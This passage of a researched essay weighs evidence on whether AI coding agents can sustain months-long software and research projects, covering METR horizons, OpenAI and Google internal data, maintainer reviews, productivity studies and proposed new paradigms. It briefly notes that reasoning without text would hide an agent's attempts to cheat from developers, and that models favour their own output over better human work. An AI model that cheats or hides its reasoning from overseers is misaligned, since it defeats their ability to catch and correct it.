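The compiler and Fermat proof projects each had an exact goal and a reference to follow, a working compiler in one case and a published argument in the other. Browser developers have conformance suites, which are large collections of tests for how a browser should behave. Willison called these suites the "cheat code" for such a project. But clear goals and references explain only part of the difference, because most SWE-Marathon tasks also have detailed specifications. Eight reproduce existing software libraries or tools, and five clone well-known products.

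Resources differed far more. SWE-Marathon gives an agent 2 to 10 hours without disclosing the limit. Carlini's 16 agents had up to about 5,400 agent-hours for their compiler, at least 500 times as much. Carlini also kept improving the tests, which the agents could run at any time. In SWE-Marathon, agents usually have some visible tests, but stricter hidden ones decide the result. The gains from test results in LongCLI-Bench suggest that this feedback matters a great deal.

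The standard of success differed too. LongCLI-Bench requires every test to pass, so a compiler that passes 99% of its tests would count as a failure. Companies also publish projects that worked, whereas a benchmark counts every attempt. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and several of Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed.

Formal proofs have another advantage over software. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, later proofs can rely on it without breaking it. An agent's mistake stays in one unfinished proof, whereas in the compiler every new feature could break an old one. This helps explain how the Fermat proof could grow to 13 million lines while the compiler ran into trouble at 100,000, though the proof was also written with a newer model.

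None of these projects gives a time horizon as METR defines it. Much of the Fermat proof, for example, divides into separate problems, so 1,000 agents could finish it in little more than a day, but METR wouldn't count those problems as one long task. A project in which each decision depends on the one before would gain much less from a large team.

Still, the demonstrations show that the current approach can sustain work for weeks without a new paradigm. Models with fixed weights and limited context windows built large, working systems, even though individual agents made mistakes and forgot what they had done. The agents stayed on task mostly because of ordinary engineering, such as shared task lists, version control and automatic tests.

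These projects don't show whether agents can work out a project's goals along the way, because a person set the target at the start of each one, and usually a program could measure how close the agents were. Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language, reviewed the compiler's code. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and thought that rewriting and translating existing software was becoming a job for AI. But he saw AI coding as automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

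Agents can sometimes work out their own approach to a fixed goal. Anthropic describes how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Nobody gave Claude a proof to follow. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 helper agents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a partial result.

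In a commercial project, the goal might change during the work. Customers may reject the first version, two departments may want incompatible features, or a month of use may show that the original request was a mistake. An agent then has to decide what to build as well as how to build it, and it can't use an existing test suite to check whether it chose well. Cursor's three-week migration is the closest of these projects to everyday software work, because it changed a product that people already used. But people had chosen the new framework, and the agents' code was still waiting for review.

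## How well do agents do on ordinary software and research work?

Most of the work people give coding agents, such as watching a training run overnight or fixing a slow script, never appears in a benchmark or a company's announcement. Some of the best records of this work come from AI companies, where researchers use agents all day. OpenAI published two reports on its own researchers in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

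### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The main figures from November cover tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR times professionals doing its tasks. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by estimated length. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours work with a visible result, such as a program that either runs or crashes, over work that a colleague would have to read and think about. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two reports' figures don't form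 one series.

The rise from March to October reflects changes in what researchers delegated as well as changes in the models. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). If these were the only two kinds of task and the agents never improved, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would still raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. Monitoring's share did grow between January and August, according to the September report, but researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer work, which should have lowered the success rates. The time bands control for a task's length but not its kind, so it is hard to tell even whether the changing mix raised or lowered the figures.

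Agents also needed a lot of steering. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

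Researchers still seem to find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In October, agents ran for an average of the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. Running time and spending measure how much people use agents, but are weak evidence of what the agents accomplish. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments after attendance fell.

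Researchers complained to OpenAI that agents had poor research judgment and produced "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share.

### Why company data and benchmarks disagree by a factor of 33

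An agent can manage a work week on METR's tasks yet fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, which seems inconsistent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that forecasters have been reading the wrong charts. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. His Google data come from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

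METR hadn't measured all the models Naam needed, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style horizons. He also estimated the best horizon available from any model on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

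Naam's figure of 12 minutes for 80% success follows fairly directly from OpenAI's figures, even though agents finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's S-shaped curve can be drawn through the October success rates by placing the two bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a scale of doublings. The curve crosses 50% at about 2 hours 10 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. These times are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with agents still finishing 35% of tasks that take a day. The 16-minute estimate extrapolates well below the two bands, but it is close to Naam's.

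Google's figure comes from a second company with its own staff and record-keeping, so although a quirk in OpenAI's classifier might explain one very short horizon, it can't explain both. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, which it described as easier and more verifiable.

Naam's post answers three objections, the first of which is that the capabilities index may be the wrong measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. Converting index points into hours also assumes that a relationship found among earlier, weaker models still holds for the newest ones. Naam's ratio also depends on which models he compares. For OpenAI, it is 33 when he matches the models on both sides, and 133 when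 he compares OpenAI's data with the best horizon available anywhere. The matched figure is fairer, since OpenAI's researchers can't be expected to get results from a model they don't use.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Some evidence, discussed below, suggests a lead in practical work, but Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. By Anthropic's own measure, reported by The Rundown AI, the share of its research and development that Claude led rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude. METR's staff saw much more evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. A lead wouldn't change the factor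 of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with themselves, but it would make OpenAI's 12 minutes a poor guide to the best agents.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a job that failed because of broken hardware. METR's suite has few such tasks, since a person has finished most of them. If 20% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands were impossible, success on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. This modest assumption makes a large difference, but it accounts for less than a factor of three.

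A bigger difference lies in whose hours each side counts. METR times people who are new to the project. In METR's original paper from 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. OpenAI's estimates refer only to "a human". If that human is a researcher who knows the code, one of OpenAI's hours could equal 5 to 18 of METR's. Together with the guess about impossible tasks, this would account for a factor of somewhere between 13 and 48. The whole of Naam's 33 could therefore come from the way the two sides measure, or a factor of about two and a half could be left over as worse performance. (The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gives for errors in METR's human times is small by comparison.)

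METR's and OpenAI's horizons measure different things. METR's is the length of a self-contained task, with complete instructions and an automatic check, that an agent can finish, measured by how long the task would take a newcomer. OpenAI's is the length of whatever its researchers chose to delegate, and a single intervention disqualifies a task, even if the researcher only added something missing from the request. Naam is right that nobody should read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work, but he goes too far in calling METR's chart wrong, because METR has said much the same about its own figures. Still, the company data measure time in a way that is more relevant to whether agents can take over projects that occupy skilled people for months.

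### Whether the gap is growing

If the ratio between the two horizons stayed at 33, the shorter horizon would lag the longer one by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace of METR's trend. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would make extrapolating from that trend less reliable.

The same curve drawn through OpenAI's bands gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. At those rates, the horizon would grow about fivefold in a year on OpenAI's internal tasks and tenfold on METR's. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The curve implies that agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

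Each curve has only two points, the mix of tasks behind them changes, and the 80% figures lie outside the bands, so I wouldn't rely on the difference between 5 and 3.6 months.

The slow growth at 80% is more worrying, because a person who delegates a task has to check everything an unreliable agent returns. If the five-month pace held, then in about two and a half years agents would have a 50% chance of completing a month of a researcher's work unaided.

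### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Even when a change passes the tests, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) reads the code before merging it to check that it fits with the rest of the project, that others will understand it, and that it comes with its own tests and documentation.

METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automated tests score it. In a small study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real issues. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge.

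A larger review, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such verdicts vary, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

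The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the agents had one attempt each. A human contributor would have read the maintainer's comments and tried again, and some of the rejected changes needed only tidying. The result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about a limit on the agents, but it affects how to read the scores in the opening section. A model that scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified was solving perhaps 40% of the problems to a standard the projects would accept.

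On a long project, untidy changes also accumulate. Each one makes the code a little harder for an agent to understand in the next session, but doesn't cause any test to fail.

### Whether agents make developers faster

METR has also studied developers who work with AI instead of handing the task over to it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

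The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain than a newcomer, and prompting, waiting and correcting took more time than the AI saved. Their misjudgment, now the best-known part of the finding, is a good reason to distrust surveys of how much time AI saves, including those inside AI companies.

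METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, more developers and over 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks now took about 18% less time with AI. For 47 new recruits, tasks took about 4% less time with AI, but both confidence intervals included zero.

The experiment had also stopped working properly. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the figures are likely too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR decided to change the design, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another way to estimate the savings.

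The change from a 19% loss to a probable gain took about a year. It is better evidence of progress outside benchmarks than most because it came from the same group of people doing the same sort of work. But an agent can save time without working autonomously. For example, it can save an hour by drafting a change that a person has to repair before the task is finished. These developers also still chose the tasks and approved the results.

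### Tests of judgment

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 was strong at engineering but weak in judgment. The model solved some of the 38 tasks it was given from among METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

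METR found in November that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful, but the models had improved at designing them. According to Newsroom America, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running.

In another task from the November update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program or experiment can check such a score. The task is relevant to software because an engineer who compares two designs before either is built also has to judge arguments without a test. METR (2026) had already used a benchmark of conceptual argument in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1.

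In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, the analysis of a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 still averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A report could score 82% and still fall short if most of it was fine but a colleague would send back the rest. Models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have agents review each other.

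The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra is also relevant to Naam's argument, because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. An index that doesn't reflect a gap this large can't be a precise guide to practical work. Epoch's separate InnovationEval project studies whether AI can automate AI research and development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) sums up the early evidence as "No".

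### Freelance projects

Gains on paid work have been fastest on the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collects projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as product animations, architectural drawings, small games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

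In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were crude, with damaged files or half of the work missing. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the projects in the index aren't software, and labs can't easily write a program to check whether an animation is good. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore suggests that agents can improve even at work that is hard to verify automatically. But each project comes with a finished brief that doesn't change partway through, so the client has already made most of the decisions about what to produce.

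### A lasting divide or a delay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect such a gap is that current training relies on reinforcement learning, which works best when results can be judged quickly and reliably. It may take months to judge a choice of research direction or software design. If labs keep improving agents on the tasks they can score, agents could become excellent at well-specified work but remain mediocre at defining what needs to be done.

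The other reading is that open-ended work is improving in the same way, but with a lag. Every measure tracked for about a year has risen. Unassisted success at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months, METR's developers went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, and the evaluation designs went from clearly below METR's bar to just above it. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

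Agents have improved on at least some work that lacks an automatic check, and the Remote Labor Index is the clearest evidence of this. The gap between this work and automatically checked work may still be widening as agents improve at both, and OpenAI's slower doubling is weak evidence that it is. For delegated tasks with a clear brief, the record fits a delay of a year or two behind the benchmarks better than it fits a hard limit.

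There is hardly any data from which to project a trend in how well agents decide what to build. METR's ratings of evaluation designs provide only two data points, both on a verbal scale, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Company logs won't provide the missing data soon, because OpenAI's researchers still do nearly all of the high-level planning themselves.

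## What alternatives to the current recipe are proposed, and how strong is the case for them?

Agents are still weakest at work that no program can check, and several well-known researchers doubt that more training of the same kind will fix this. Some of their proposals would let a language model's weights change while it works, and others would replace language models altogether. The evidence is weaker for proposals that differ more from the current recipe. Those closest to it have been tested on coding benchmarks, while the most radical have attracted investment but are supported mainly by essays and early research.

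### Weights that change during use

Test-time training updates a model's weights during use. It usually leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the network's behavior. This might keep an agent from losing track of its task in a long session and let it carry what it learns from one job to the next.

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem. Every five steps, its program trains the adapter to predict the agent's latest message, the environment's latest output or a short progress note. When the agent is stuck, training on a failed action can make the agent more likely to repeat it, so the program gives less weight to text it has already trained on. A token in a phrase that has appeared three times in earlier updates counts a quarter as much as a new one.

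The method raised success on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, by up to 4.9 percentage points, but nearly doubled the running time. On household tasks in a text-only simulation, a model with 9 billion weights improved from 50.7% to 55.7%. A weaker model that had solved 1.9% of these tasks never got above 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the updates mostly protect skills a model already has. The method discards the adapter after every task, so nothing carries over to the next one.

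*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares keeping the adapter from task to task with the simpler method of leaving records of earlier attempts in the context. The agent, built on an open model with 9 billion weights, worked through 109 tasks in four environments, one of which consisted of 22 issues from a single Python project. It made 16 parallel attempts at a time, and its score counted only the attempts it made before learning anything from the task.

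Average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4% with the best way of keeping records in context. Adding reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts raised it to 51.6%, so the context alone provided nine-tenths of the total gain. Agents with old records in context often skipped inspecting the new problem and checking their fix, and reinforcement learning partly restored both steps.

A stream of 22 issues gives an adapter little to learn from. After months on a project, an agent would have far more experience than its context could hold, so weight updates might help much more. But Mirtaheri and colleagues also gave the agent 16 tries at a time and a grade for each, which few employers could offer. Choosing an update method is also difficult. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) found that no fixed method worked well in all cases, and got nearly twice the benefit of an unchanged model by training a policy to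 manage the updates.

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) builds the updating into the network itself. Its model, Hope, changes some groups of weights often and others rarely, so recent details needn't overwrite lasting knowledge. Removing or altering Hope's components one at a time made the model worse at predicting text, at answering common-sense questions, or at both. Good scores on those tests are weak evidence that a model can run a software project.

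Weight updates also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. In the billing project, the developer mentioned the rounding module once. An update would have to store that remark without disturbing anything else, which is easier to do with a line in a notes file. Updates are better suited to learning a colleague's taste, because it comes across in hundreds of small corrections that nobody would think to write down.

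### Reasoning without text

When a language model reasons, it computes an internal state of thousands of numbers at each step but passes only one chosen token back to its input. Coconut, a method researchers at Meta published in December 2024, passes back the state itself. The state can keep several possible next steps open instead of committing the model to one idea, as a written sentence does. In principle, this could help an agent avoid settling on a bad plan too early.

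The Meta team tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On logic puzzles that require looking several steps ahead, GPT-2 solved 97% with Coconut, compared with 78% when it reasoned in text. On school arithmetic, it solved 34% with Coconut and 43% with text. A coding agent would gain less from skipping text than a model solving a puzzle does, because it has to write text whenever it calls a tool. Developers would also be unable to read the agent's reasoning, which is one of the main ways they notice that it has misunderstood a request or is trying to cheat.

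### Learning from the agent's own experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, proposed a larger change in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI would soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and coding. They wanted agents to learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate sessions, and to be rewarded for measurable effects on the world instead of a person's opinion of their plans. An agent rewarded for a year of reliable billing, for example, would eventually lose reward for a bad design, even if that design passed every test in the first week.

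One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This is close to the current recipe, which also trains on human examples first and then with a verifier. The difference is that a larger share of AlphaProof's training came from the second stage, and labs have been moving in that direction as they spend more on reinforcement learning.

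Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported in January, and his company's plan goes much further. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, whose venture firm Sequoia is investing in the company, describe a plan to build a "superlearner" that learns without pretraining or imitating anyone. They think such a system could rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself.

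A coding agent trained this way, without ever having seen code, would almost never pass a test, so it would have hardly any successes to learn from. Go avoids this problem because every game ends with a winner and a program can play against itself at a suitable level from the start. The coding agent would also have to discover the human language that software requests are written in and what people find useful.

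Given this, the approach is unlikely to produce coding agents soon, though it could still work in the long run. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. In September, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that three of the new hires had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Long software projects lack the constant, exact scoring that games provide.

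Sutton has long held that imitation is the wrong foundation. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models mimic people and don't work out for themselves what to do. More recently, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and objected to the term "continual learning", saying that "all learning is continual". He and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations. A company's codebase, customers and staff are a fair example of such a world. They also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", although current labs rely on it heavily.

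A network that keeps learning tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units. In tests he and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024, ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn over long sequences of image-classification tasks, while networks trained with the method kept it. But losing the ability to learn is a different problem from forgetting, and the networks tested were tiny compared with a frontier language model.

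Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, shares part of this view. The Decoder reports that he left OpenAI to found Core Automation and sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces.

### Sutskever and the problem of generalisation

Ilya Sutskever has explained what is wrong with the current recipe more clearly than what should replace it. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was returning to research. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, summarises his view that more data and compute will still bring progress but are unlikely to repeat the leaps of the previous decade. He considered it a fundamental problem that models generalise far worse than people.

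In the interview, Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, though he thought models were a more extreme case. He expected a student who did well after only 100 hours of practice to have the better career. On this view, labs can make a model excellent at any kind of task they think to train it on, but a months-long project will keep producing situations that nobody thought of. Epoch AI's finding that models reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts fits this view.

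Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that it had also arranged to use that computing platform. 机器之心 wrote in late August that the company had published no research in its two years. That month, investors were hinting at a first model, and one commentator repeated an unverified rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning. If Globes is right that the product is a language model, Sutskever may have found an addition to the current recipe rather than a replacement for it.

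Sutskever's position has changed the most of the four. He was OpenAI's chief scientist during the "age of scaling", which he now considers over, while Sutton, Silver and LeCun were already sceptical of relying on human text.

### World models and planning

At a conference in Paris in February 2025, Yann LeCun called for a different kind of system, one that learns world models ("basically mental models of how the world works") from sensory input, has a lasting memory, and plans its actions, possibly at several levels of detail. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his remarks.

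AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, describes the approach on its website. A network turns input such as a video frame into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, like the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The system then predicts how that representation will change if it takes a certain action. It plans by simulating different sequences of actions, then carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. This lets it reject a bad action before taking it. LeCun's older argument is that a language model could make errors it can't recover from because it writes one token after another.

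By July 2026, LeCun's criticism of language models did not rule out capable coding agents. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but not a route to real intelligence. Code is such a sequence, and programming isn't among the applications that AMI Labs names, which include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. LeCun could therefore be right about robots and household chores even if language models go on to complete months-long software projects.

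Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's circle released new preprints in late May on the theory behind his approach, and that current models remain brittle. In September, an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

World models can be built with today's methods, too. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a world model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. World Labs pretrained it on text, images, video and 3D data, and expects it to keep improving with more compute.

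Planning with predicted consequences could still be useful for code. An agent can run the compiler to learn whether its program compiles, but it has no similar way to test how a design decision will turn out over the next three months. A model that could estimate how much rework Lua's single number type would cause by version 5.3 would address the kind of mistake that tests miss. It would have to learn from the histories of software projects, which consist of text and code, so a language model may be a better starting point than a model trained on video.

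### From a flaw to a new paradigm

Even if all of these criticisms are correct, coding agents need a new paradigm only if a flaw is serious enough to stop long software projects, no scaffold can work around it, and nothing added to a language model can repair it.

| Flaw in the current recipe | Importance for long coding projects | Workaround in the scaffold | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed after deployment | Probably high for taste and habits, lower for facts | Notes, search and long contexts | Test-time training, with small gains so far |
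| One reward at the end of a long attempt teaches little | High | Splitting the project into shorter tasks | Curricula and rewards for partial progress |
| Little understanding of the physical world | Low | None needed | World models |
| Poor generalisation beyond the training tasks | High | Plans and answers from a person | More varied training tasks, or an unknown method |

The argument is weakest where it concerns the physical world, because software such as a billing system doesn't involve physics. The models' fixed weights do matter, but shared files and tests were enough to keep the two-week compiler project going.

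The case based on generalisation is much better. Workarounds and new training tasks deal with difficulties that somebody has already identified, so a system that generalises poorly will still fail on the others. Human help isn't a solution, because an agent that needs it isn't working autonomously. Optimists can answer that poor generalisation might matter less, even if it persists, as labs train on so many kinds of work that few situations are really new. The best time horizon on METR's tasks grew about 27-fold after o3, while models presumably still had this flaw. But those tasks resemble what labs train on more closely than a changing commercial project does, so the growth is only moderate evidence against Sutskever.

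Criticism of the current recipe isn't evidence for any particular replacement. A new kind of system has to match what language models can already do before its advantages matter, and language models keep improving. The lack of coding results from the new companies is weak evidence against their ideas, because most are young and several aren't trying to build coding agents. The lack of results is a better reason to doubt that any of them will overtake language models at coding within a year or two.

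### How a smooth curve can contain inventions

METR's trend, which forecasters often treat as evidence that no new ideas are needed, spans several changes in method. It starts with GPT-2, which did little more than continue text, then includes models trained to follow instructions and use tools, and later reasoning models. By Lambert's definition in Interconnects, the move to reasoning models was a paradigm shift.

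More pretraining alone would probably not have kept some of these measures rising as fast. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining than GPT-4 but wasn't a reasoning model. It scored 37% on AIME 2024, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a few weeks earlier, scored 87% at its highest setting. A chart of only the best model at each date doesn't show that gains from pretraining alone were flattening.

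Suppose each new method lengthens the time horizon 16-fold over 16 months and then stops working. If the next method always arrives just as the previous one stops, the horizon doubles every four months and the trend line looks straight, even though each method's gains run out. If one method arrives eight months late, the horizon falls two doublings, or a factor of four, below the trend. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 12, so it might take a while to confirm the delay.

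Real inventions are less regular. When reasoning models arrived, the trend continued with a shorter doubling time. Many labs try many ideas at once, and when one disappoints, another can often take its place, so overall progress is steadier than progress from any single idea.

Both sides therefore infer too much from the curve. Anyone who extends it is assuming that new ideas will keep arriving at about the past rate, which is a bigger assumption than that labs will keep buying chips. Sceptics may be right that today's methods will run out, but a stall need not follow, because progress continued when earlier methods ran out. AI that speeds up the search for new methods would make a stall even less likely.

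The averaging fails if progress depends on one invention that nothing else can replace. Lambert thought that true continual learning would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough, far less predictable than reasoning models had been. If long projects require continual learning, having many other good ideas doesn't help much, and smooth past progress gives little information about when it will arrive.

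### Deciding in advance what would count

Suppose that in 2028 an agent completes a six-month software project alone. The agent is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and every night it trains an adapter on the day's work. Optimists will say that the current recipe got there with some engineering, while sceptics will say that continual learning was the missing paradigm, as they predicted.

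Under current terminology, both sides could claim to be right. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning continually if it writes what it learns during use into its weights or some other writable state. By that standard, an agent with a notes file might already qualify. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that the distinction between training a model and using it is giving way to a range of update speeds. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists scaling and paradigm shifts as separate paths to superintelligence, but the nightly adapter could count as either.

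A fair test of whether a new paradigm is needed requires a fixed definition of the current recipe. One reasonable choice is everything used in commercial coding agents at the beginning of December 2026, including reasoning in text, summaries, notes, helper agents and rewards for partial progress. If agents built only from these parts can complete half of a varied set of month-long projects without human help, no new paradigm was needed, even if a later invention does better.

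If a new method is involved, the next step is to remove it and give the older recipe ten times the compute. The method counts as an efficiency gain if the older recipe catches up, and as a paradigm shift if the older recipe remains far behind, say with less than half the time horizon. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but both sides can agree on them beforehand. Reasoning models would probably have passed a test like this in 2025, so needing another paradigm shift wouldn't by itself be a reason to expect decades of delay.

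The comparison has to use long software projects, because a method can be a breakthrough for robots or logic puzzles and make no difference for them. For continual learning, the older agent should also get the same experience as text, as in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues. Otherwise researchers would credit weight updates for information that a notes file could have supplied. To tell whether a method adds to the current recipe or replaces it, researchers can remove the pretrained language model and see whether the rest of the system can still learn to do the work.

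They would take the 2028 agent, switch off its nightly training, store its records in files, give it ten times the compute and start it on another set of six-month projects.

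## What have forecasters predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Since early 2025, people on both sides have published forecasts specific enough to check. Sceptics who expected an early plateau were wrong. The best-known optimists overestimated progress for 2025, and several then underestimated it for 2026.

### Forecasts of a stall

Thane Ruthenis made one of the most detailed sceptical forecasts in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis expected that no known method would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Models would keep improving, but with steeply diminishing returns in real use. Reinforcement learning would make them reliable tools for fixed kinds of task. These gains would not carry over to work whose results are hard to check. By the 2030s language models would be useful throughout the economy, but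 there would be no broadly capable agents and no autonomous engineers as productive as ten human ones. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach to AGI eventually, probably in the 2030s.

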